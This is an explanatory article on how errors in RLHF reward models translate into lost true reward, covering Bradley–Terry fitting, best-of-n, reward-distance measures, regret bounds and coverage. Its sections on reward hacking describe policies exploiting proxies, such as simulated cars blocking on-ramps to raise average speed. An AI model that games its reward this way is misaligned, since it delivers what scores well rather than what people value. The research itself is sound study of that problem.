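# How errors in a proxy reward model affect policy quality, and why accuracy on noisy labels can miss them

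## Proxy reward, true reward and the policy trained between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can pick the better of two, and RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they optimize the language model to produce responses with high scores. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is still the dominant method for training on preferences, although developers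 now combine it with training on example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Developers want a language model to give responses with high true reward, which is the value a response actually has. They cannot compute true reward, so they optimize the model against a proxy, the reward model. The policy is the language model being optimized, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and the base policy is the same model before this optimization. Errors in the proxy can lead the policy towards responses that score well but have little value. The resulting loss in true reward depends on much more than the number of errors.

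### From two summaries to a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a woman describes her anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming with her, and she fears that she will cry and cause offence. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together.

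Seven labelers compared two model-written summaries of a post. In Summary A, the poster doubts whether to try on dresses and whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but wrongly includes the doubt about trying on dresses, while B is accurate but omits most of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate a hard case, so the split is closer than usual.

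It is also unusual to have seven opinions on one pair. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A dataset like that would have a single entry for the wedding post, either "A beat B" or "B beat A", depending on who labeled it.

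To turn such entries into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is that item's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response y to a prompt x is e raised to the power r(x, y), the probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

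P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to pick either. A judge picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

Fitting the proxy means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each labeled pair the logistic loss is

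−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so confident mistakes are expensive. With the seven votes on the wedding post and nothing else, the loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 4/7. That puts A ahead of B by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

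A real reward model uses the same weights to score every pair. Developers start from a language model, add an output layer that produces one number, and adjust the weights to fit all the pairs at once. Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 comparisons. The scores of the two wedding summaries therefore depend on what the model has learned from thousands of other posts, and the model can also score summaries that no labeler has seen. Optimization relies on those scores, but they can contain errors that no one has checked for.

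The labels determine the scores for each prompt only up to an additive constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy under the penalized objective described below. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Developers often shift the scores so that some reference set averages zero, but this convention adds no information about quality.

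### Two ways to optimize against the scores

The simplest method, best-of-n, leaves the base policy unchanged. The developer draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which response is kept.

A larger n means harder optimization, and the usual yardstick for how hard is the KL divergence between the resulting policy π and the base policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, in units called nats. For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

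KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, we rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u be the share of the base policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-n therefore needs many samples to move far from the base policy. The divergence is 1.4 nats at n = 10, about 5.9 at n = 1,000, and only about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

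The formula is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression as a bound. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which assumes that no single response has appreciable probability. Beirami and colleagues show that this fails badly for a policy with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n picks the better response every time, its KL divergence from the base policy is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long free-form text, where the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, the formula is close to exact.

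Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces a response, the proxy scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so that the policy maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. With β = 0 there is no penalty, and the developer limits optimization only by deciding when to stop. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments that way.

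For β above zero the best policy has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the base policy tilted towards high scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the base policy could write only the two wedding summaries, each half the time, and that the proxy puts A ahead by 0.29. With β = 1 the optimal policy writes A 57% of the time, which simply reproduces the vote. With β = 0.1 it writes A 95% of the time, and with β = 0.01 practically always. A near tie among labelers becomes a fixed habit of the policy, although the proxy has not changed at all.

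Real training only approximates the tilted policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and takes too much computation to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to get direct preference optimization, which computes an implied reward from the policy's probabilities and fits it directly to the preference pairs. This removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

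### The reward nobody can observe

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the procedure assumes an unknown ground-truth reward. Developers want the policy to earn as much of this reward as possible, so they maximize the proxy in the hope that the true reward rises too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the reward model approximates human preferences, not the ground-truth reward.

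Even more careful labeling may not reveal the true reward, as the InstructGPT project illustrates. Its labelers followed the researchers' written instructions, but they had to guess what users wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves. The researchers asked them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, explaining that this was what they really cared about. The proxy was therefore trained on choices made under a different standard from the one used in the final evaluation.

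Researchers' own judgments don't settle what the true reward is. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, but they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Their labelers agreed with them about 77% of the time. Researchers who need a true reward they can compute have to build one. Gao and colleagues, for instance, use a large fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward.

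There may also be no single true reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if everyone shares one reward and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough labels on each pair will recover it up to a constant. This guarantee fails when people want different things, because the labels then mix different preferences. With perhaps one comparison per person and no record of who made it, nobody can separate the labels into groups of people with similar preferences.

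Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the fitted reward represents in that case. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. When asked, most of them prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. In an illustration with invented numbers, 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10, so mentioning it is worth an average of 1.2 units per user. But the labels record only which option each user prefers, not by how much. Since 80% of them go against mentioning the grant, the fitted reward scores it log 4, or about 1.4, lower than the alternative.

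More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They also show that labelers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. Assuming one true reward therefore means deciding whose preferences count and how to add them up, and treating the remaining disagreement as noise. The 4–3 vote on the wedding post could come from seven people making errors about the same standard, or from four people who care more about coverage and three who care more about accuracy, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

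### Three gaps

Suppose someone has decided that a thin summary is better than a false one, so the true reward favors summary B. Three different things can still go wrong, and they are easy to confuse.

The labels can disagree with the true reward. Most of the seven labelers chose A, so a dataset with one label per pair would probably record the wrong winner. Such errors are called label noise, and they exist before anyone trains a model.

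The proxy can disagree with the labels, so developers hold back some labeled pairs and measure its accuracy as the share it orders the same way as the labels. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training and 69.6% for labelers whose choices were not. Neither calculation uses the true reward. Suppose the true reward favors B but the recorded label favors A. Measured accuracy then counts a proxy that favors A as correct and one that favors B as wrong. True accuracy, which compares the proxy's ordering with the true reward's, would score both the other way round.

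The policy can also fall short of the best achievable policy, which is the one that the same optimization would produce from the same base policy and under the same limits if it used the true reward instead of the proxy. The regret is the difference in true reward between the two policies. With best-of-16, it is the average difference in true reward between the best of the sixteen summaries and the one the proxy scores highest. The proxy's mistake about A and B adds no regret if one of the other fourteen summaries is both accurate and complete and the proxy scores it highest. If B is the best of the sixteen and the proxy scores A highest, the loss is the full difference in true reward between them. A single summary that the proxy greatly overrates can cause a much larger loss, without affecting measured accuracy if no labeled pair contains a summary of that kind.

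In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". He also cites three kinds of error described by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind PPO: the reward model cannot fit the preferences perfectly, it overfits its training set, or the policy trains too hard against it. The first two concern how well the reward model fits the labels, but the list has no separate category for incorrect labels.

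Developers can roughly estimate label noise by having several people label the same pair, and they can compute measured accuracy as soon as they have trained a reward model. They care about regret but cannot compute it without the true reward. They therefore need to know how much they can infer about regret from label noise and measured accuracy.

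## Ways to define the error of a reward model and the loss of a policy

Even when every label is correct, two proxies with the same accuracy can cause different amounts of regret. Suppose the base policy produces four responses to one prompt, A to D, each with probability 1/4. Their true rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. Four proxies score these responses, each with a different mistake. For each proxy, the developer picks the response with the highest score, so the regret is the true reward of A minus the true reward of the pick.

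| | A | B | C | D | Mean squared error | Ranking accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Proxy 1 (adds 5 to each) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 25 | 100% | 0 |
| Proxy 2 (swaps the top two) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.005 | 83% | 0.1 |
| Proxy 3 (swaps the bottom two) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 83% | 0 |
| Proxy 4 (overrates the worst) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 50% | 1.0 |

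The three measures rank the proxies differently. Proxy 2 has the smallest squared error and proxy 1 has by far the largest, although proxy 1 has perfect accuracy and no regret. Proxies 2 and 3 have the same accuracy, each getting one pair out of six wrong, but only proxy 2 has any regret.

### Errors in the scores and errors in the order

Mean squared error is the average of (proxy score − true reward)² over some set of responses. Proxy 1 is off by 5 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 25. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out more generally that multiplying a reward by a large constant can take it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it orders any two policies. Conversely, if a reward is multiplied by a tiny constant, the result and its negative are almost identical but order policies in opposite ways.

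Squared error penalizes a proxy for adding a constant to every score for one prompt. This shouldn't count as an error, because the constant doesn't change the best-of-n pick, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that it doesn't change the optimal policy under the penalized objective either.

Tripling all scores doesn't affect best-of-n, but under the penalized objective it has the same effect as dividing β by 3. The resulting policy is the same if the developer holds the KL divergence fixed, but moves further from the base policy if β is left unchanged. The developer can therefore correct for scale, and Razin and colleagues normalize scores before comparing reward models. This only works if the factor is the same for every prompt. If a proxy triples its scores on cooking questions but not on medical ones, the policy will move further on cooking questions, and no single β can correct for that.

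Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, avoids both problems because it uses only the sign of each score difference. As a result, a swap that causes a loss of 0.1 counts the same as one that causes a loss of 0.9. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set. If every test pair has a good response (A or B) and a bad one (C or D), proxies 2 and 3 both score 100%.

Some test sets instead compare one chosen response with several rejected ones, and count the proxy as correct only if the chosen response outscores them all. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy this way. With A as the chosen response, proxies 1 and 3 pass while proxies 2 and 4 fail. This measure distinguishes proxy 2 from proxy 3, but not a loss of 0.1 from a loss of 1.0.

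Shang and colleagues object that accuracy counts all misrankings as equally harmful. They analyze policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, and find that a wrong score for any response other than the best one available usually does little harm if it is below the policy's average score at the start of training. Proxy 3's errors are of this kind, since its two wrong scores are 0 and 0.2 and its average score is 0.525. They also prove that some errors help. Training can stall for a long time on a mediocre response that the base policy produces more often than the best one, and a proxy that underrates the mediocre response can prevent this. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

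Kendall's τ and Spearman's coefficient measure rank correlation, but neither gives extra weight to the top of the list, where best-of-n makes its choice. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it contains the same information as accuracy. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, and it penalizes a response more heavily the further apart its two ranks are. It is 0.8 for both proxy 2 and proxy 3, and −0.2 for proxy 4.

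The Bradley–Terry model converts score gaps into probabilities, and calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from the proxy's accuracy. To compute it, researchers group pairs with similar gaps into bins, take the absolute difference between the average probability and the proxy's accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. A gap of 2 implies a probability of 88%, so if the proxy is right on only 75% of such pairs, that bin has an error of 13 percentage points.

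A well-calibrated proxy can still be useless. If its scores are random and almost equal, they imply probabilities near 50%, and it will be right about half the time. Calibration also requires labels that vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With noise-free labels, the true reward in the table orders all six pairs correctly, but its gaps imply an average probability of only 65%, which gives a calibration error of 0.35. Proxy 4, with all its pairs in one bin, has a lower calibration error of 0.11, because it is right half the time and its average implied probability is 61%.

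### Distances that discard harmless differences

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores harmless changes by construction. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It applies to tasks in which an agent takes many steps, moving from state to state and collecting reward as it goes. In such tasks a wider class of changes is harmless. Suppose someone assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds

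γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Over a whole run the additions cancel from one step to the next. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that. Researchers call this potential shaping. A constant added to each prompt's scores is the one-step case, with the prompt as the starting state.

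EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here a is the action taken, S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping raises Φ(s), the first term falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of moves, the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the distance because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

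For the single prompt in the table, with equal weight on the four responses, ρ is the correlation between the proxy's scores and the true rewards. The EPIC distances of proxies 1 to 4 are 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.60. EPIC correctly treats proxy 1 as perfect. But because C and D are further apart in true reward than A and B, it places proxy 2 closer to the true reward than proxy 3, even though proxy 2 has higher regret.

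EPIC has other weaknesses. Its standard form draws states independently, so it may evaluate the reward on impossible transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) warn in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this takes a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues add that EPIC sometimes assigns a positive distance to two rewards that order all policies identically. This can happen when an action has several possible outcomes. Moving reward between those outcomes doesn't change the ordering of policies if the action's expected reward stays the same, but EPIC's standard form retains the difference.

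Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, which takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that removes both potential shaping and changes among an action's outcomes that preserve its expected reward. For a language model that writes a single response, one way to do this is to subtract the average score that some fixed policy earns on the prompt.
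2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardized rewards.

These steps leave only the direction of each reward, and STARC distance behaves like the angle between the two directions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. They also prove bounds linking it to worst-case regret. On small random tasks, it correlated better with regret than EPIC did (0.86 against 0.78 with comparable settings).

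If step 1 subtracts the plain average and steps 2 and 3 use Euclidean length, the STARC distance for each proxy in the table is exactly twice the EPIC distance, so STARC also ranks proxy 2 ahead of proxy 3. This ranking is reasonable for a measure of worst-case regret, which covers the choice between any two policies, including one that always writes C and one that always writes D. But a developer who can always pick A never has to choose between those two policies.

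EPIC, STARC and squared error all require numerical true rewards, but preference labels give only an order. Shang and colleagues give this as a main reason why ranking accuracy, which developers can estimate from human labels alone, is popular.

### Regret under a limit, and a ratio that researchers can compute

Regret depends on how far the policy is allowed to move. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the base policy:

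regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min).

J(π) is the average true reward of the policy trained on the proxy, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages possible for any policy within the limit. The result is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. The regrets in the table are already in this form, because the developer can pick any of the four responses and their true rewards run from 0 to 1.

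Under a tighter limit, the spacing of the scores also matters. Take a fifth proxy with scores of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. It ranks all the answers correctly, so its accuracy is 100% and its top pick is A. Now limit the policy to a KL divergence of 0.27 nats, which is too little to write A every time. The best policy under the true reward writes A 46% of the time and B 38%, for an average true reward of 0.82. The best policy under the fifth proxy writes A 59% of the time but B only 17%, because the proxy scores B hardly above C. Its average true reward is 0.77. An error that preserves the order of the scores, and so does no harm under best-of-n, can therefore lower the true reward in reinforcement learning.

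For a real language model nobody knows J_max, and it is hard to make training stop at a chosen KL divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore use a substitute that they call the normalized drop ratio. They optimize the same base policy π₀ twice with identical settings, once against the proxy and once against a gold reward model, and compare the gains in gold reward:

normalized drop ratio = (J(π_proxy) − J(π₀)) / (J(π_gold) − J(π₀)).

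A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means the proxy produced as large a gain as the gold model, 0 means no gain, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse. In the table, the base policy averages 0.525, so picking A gains 0.475. Proxies 1 and 3 have a ratio of 1. Proxy 2 gains 0.375, for a ratio of 0.79, and proxy 4 loses 0.525, for a ratio of −1.11.

Unlike the regret it replaces, the ratio can show that training against a proxy produced a better policy than training against the true reward. This is possible because training against the gold model may produce a policy well short of the best one. Razin and colleagues found that a proxy can lead to the better policy if the proxy's scores are more spread out than the true reward's over the responses the policy writes. The ratio also becomes unstable when training against the gold model produces little gain, because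 its denominator is then close to zero.

Gleave and colleagues raise a more basic objection to judging a reward by the policy it produces. The policy can do badly because the training algorithm failed, even if the reward is good, or do well because the reward's errors didn't matter in the test. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Proxy 3 has the same flaw. If a policy writes only C and D, choosing by Proxy 3 selects D and gains none of the available reward. Its zero regret in the table therefore holds only when A is available.

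### Unhackable proxies and correlated proxies

One can also ask whether a proxy could ever rank two policies in the wrong order, rather than how large its error is. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if some policy has a strictly higher average proxy score than another but a strictly lower average true reward. If no such policies exist, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward.

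Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen is worth 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. It is hard to guess from the proxy alone that leaving out two rooms makes it hackable when leaving out one does not.

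The proxy in the safe case is unhackable only if the robot cannot act at random. If it can, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, while one that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing gets 0.5 on both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable (no change of policy raises one and lowers the other) only if they order every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. For a single prompt, the policies that earn a given true reward form a flat slice through the space of possible probabilities, and so do the policies that earn a given proxy score. Unless the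 two sets of slices are parallel, a small change in the probabilities can raise the proxy score and lower the true reward. If they are parallel and the rewards increase in the same direction, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

Considering only policies that are close to the best according to the proxy doesn't help, because the same argument works inside any region of policies with some volume. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. But reinforcement learning changes a language model's probabilities continuously, so a finite list poorly describes the policies the model might reach.

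By this standard, proxies 2, 3 and 4 are hackable, and so is the fifth proxy, despite its perfect accuracy. That proxy scores B at 0.3 and an even mix of A and D at 0.5, but their true rewards are 0.9 and 0.5. Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should validate the resulting policies before deployment. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts behavior with a high true reward and a low proxy score, which optimization is unlikely to find, and a hackable proxy need not cause any harm. Proxy 3, for example, is hackable but has no regret.

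Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a useful definition of reward hacking should exclude unreasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and set a threshold below which a result counts as bad. They use the base policy for both. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, measured over the base policy's behavior, is some r greater than zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

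Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, commutes tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. When the researchers optimized for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. They found the same pattern in all five environments they tested. In one of these, RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward, optimization without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2.

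This definition is much more lenient, and only proxy 4 in the table is hackable under it. Proxies 2 and 3 correlate strongly with the true reward, and their top picks beat the base policy's average of 0.525. Proxy 4 has a correlation of 0.28, which still makes it a legitimate proxy, but its top pick has a true reward of 0. Later papers have adopted the definition. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a repaired reward is not hackable.

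Under this threshold, a policy that gains only a tenth of what it could have gained doesn't count as hacking, although its regret is large. The correlation can also overstate the error because it pools all prompts. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can lower the correlation without affecting any choice between responses to the same prompt.

A proxy can also correlate highly with the true reward and still be wrong about responses that the base policy rarely writes. Suppose the base policy writes D only once in a thousand responses and splits the rest evenly between A, B and C. Proxy 4's correlation with the true reward rises from 0.28 to 0.995, but D still has the highest proxy score. Best-of-16 would select D less than 2% of the time, while best-of-5,000 would select it 99% of the time. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with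 Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward consistent with a given correlation and find that the true reward could be arbitrarily low on responses that the base policy never writes.

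## What a small reward error does and does not guarantee

There is a sound argument that a small error means a small loss if the error is small on every response. A test on sampled responses can only establish that the error is small on average, which doesn't rule out cases like proxy 4.

### A small error on every response

Suppose the proxy's score is within ε of the true reward on every response. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy score. Let π* be the policy with the highest J within whatever limits the developer sets, and π̂ the policy with the highest Ĵ within the same limits. Then:

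1. J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε, because the proxy underrates no response by more than ε.
2. Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), because no allowed policy has a higher proxy average than π̂.
3. Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + ε, because the proxy overrates no response by more than ε.

Together these show that the regret, J(π*) − J(π̂), is at most 2ε. The proof works for best-of-n, where the developer can choose only among the n drawn responses, and for a policy held within a fixed KL divergence. If training stops short of the highest average proxy reward, the shortfall is added to the bound.

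The factor of 2 is necessary. If two responses are worth 1.0 and 0.8 and the proxy scores both at 0.9, its error is 0.1, but the developer may pick the worse response and lose 0.2.

The proof uses only two errors, how much the proxy underestimates the reward of responses from π* and how much it overestimates the reward of responses from π̂. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) bases its analysis on the same split. Errors on responses that neither policy produces don't affect the bound. But π̂ depends on the proxy's errors, so a developer can't know before optimization which responses to check.

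### A small error on average

Now suppose the developer knows only the average size of the error over responses drawn from the base policy π₀. Call this average ε₁, and let e(y) be the size of the error on response y. Under another policy π, the average error is

Σ π(y) · e(y) = Σ π₀(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y)] · e(y) ≤ M · ε₁,

where M is the largest value of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). If optimization makes some response 50 times as likely, the average error can grow up to 50-fold.

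For best-of-n, M is at most n, because a response can be returned only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Beirami and colleagues show that the probability of returning a response is exactly aⁿ − bⁿ, where a is the base policy's probability of drawing a response that scores no higher than this one, and b is its probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower. The response's base probability is a − b, and the ratio of the two approaches n only when a and b are both close to 1. The error therefore grows most on rare responses at the very top of the proxy's ranking.

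The expected regret of best-of-n is at most n·ε₁, where ε₁ is the proxy's average error. If the proxy gives its highest score to the truly best of the n draws, the developer loses nothing. Otherwise, the loss is at most the sum of the proxy's errors on the best draw and the draw it scored highest, which is no more than the sum of its errors on all n draws. That larger sum averages n·ε₁. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an average error of 0.001, the developer loses at most 0.01 on average at n = 10. At n = 1,000 the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible regret.

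The largest ratio can be a pessimistic summary, since a single response may determine it. A gentler version uses the average ratio,

C(π) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses drawn from π.

C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between π and the base policy, although some papers halve it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared error under π₀).

For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The average error under best-of-1,000 is therefore at most about 22 times the root-mean-square error under the base policy. This bound grows more slowly with n than the bound based on ε₁, but it uses the root-mean-square error, which is larger than ε₁ when a few big errors dominate.

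### One response in a thousand

An invented example shows how much of this growth can happen. A base policy writes one worthless response in every 1,000, and the true reward of the rest is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy scores the ordinary responses exactly right but gives the worthless ones a score just above 1, higher than any ordinary response.

This proxy is excellent by the usual measures. Its average error is 0.001. It misorders a random pair only if exactly one of the two responses is the worthless one. This happens 0.2% of the time, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. A test set of 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of not containing the worthless response, in which case the proxy would score 100% on perfect labels.

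Best-of-n returns the worthless response whenever it turns up among the n draws. The chance that it doesn't is 0.999ⁿ, and in that case the best of n ordinary responses is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The product of the two is the true reward:

| n | How often best-of-n returns the worthless response | Average true reward | Regret | Bound (n × 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.001 |
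| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.632 | 1.000 |

True reward peaks at n = 31 and falls below the base policy's 0.5 at about n = 700. The proxy, its accuracy and its average error are the same in every row. Up to n = 100, the regret is almost as large as the bound allows, so no better general bound of this kind is available. At n = 1,000, the chi-squared version of the bound limits the average error to 0.71, and the actual error is 0.63.

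### What coverage can guarantee

A small reward error also guarantees less when the base policy rarely writes good responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure this with C(π*), which they call coverage, where π* is any better policy the developer would like to match. A low value means good coverage. If π* always gives one answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time, C(π*) is 100.

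They prove that no method, however much computation it uses, can guarantee a regret below

¼ × √(C(π*) × mean squared error).

A small average error can coexist with a large error on a rare response. A mean squared error of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of 0.1 on an answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time. A method that uses only the proxy's scores can't determine whether that answer is really 0.1 better or 0.1 worse. The formula gives a loss of at least 0.025 in this case.

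Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, Huang, Block and colleagues bound its regret by the sum of two terms, for rewards between 0 and 1:

C(π*)/n + √(n × mean squared error).

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to appear among the draws, while the second grows because responses that the proxy overrates are also more likely to appear. They also prove that, for any n, there are cases with good coverage in which best-of-n loses about as much as the second term, because the proxy's errors are on responses just rare enough to take about n draws to appear. The one-in-a-thousand example has this form at n = 1,000.

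Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a regret on the order of ε^(2/3), where ε is now the root-mean-square error. Huang, Block and colleagues show that no choice of n does better in the worst case. The limit for an ideal method is on the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, the regret is roughly 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the ideal method. Best-of-n matches the ideal rate if both the average and the largest ratio between π* and the base policy are small. But the developer still has to choose n well, and the best n depends on the coverage and the proxy's error, which are unknown and vary from prompt to prompt.

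### Pessimism

The number of draws in best-of-n controls both how thoroughly the developer searches and how far they trust the proxy. A pessimistic method separates the two. It judges each response or policy by a low estimate of its reward, lower where the data are less informative, to avoid choosing one whose high score is backed by little evidence.

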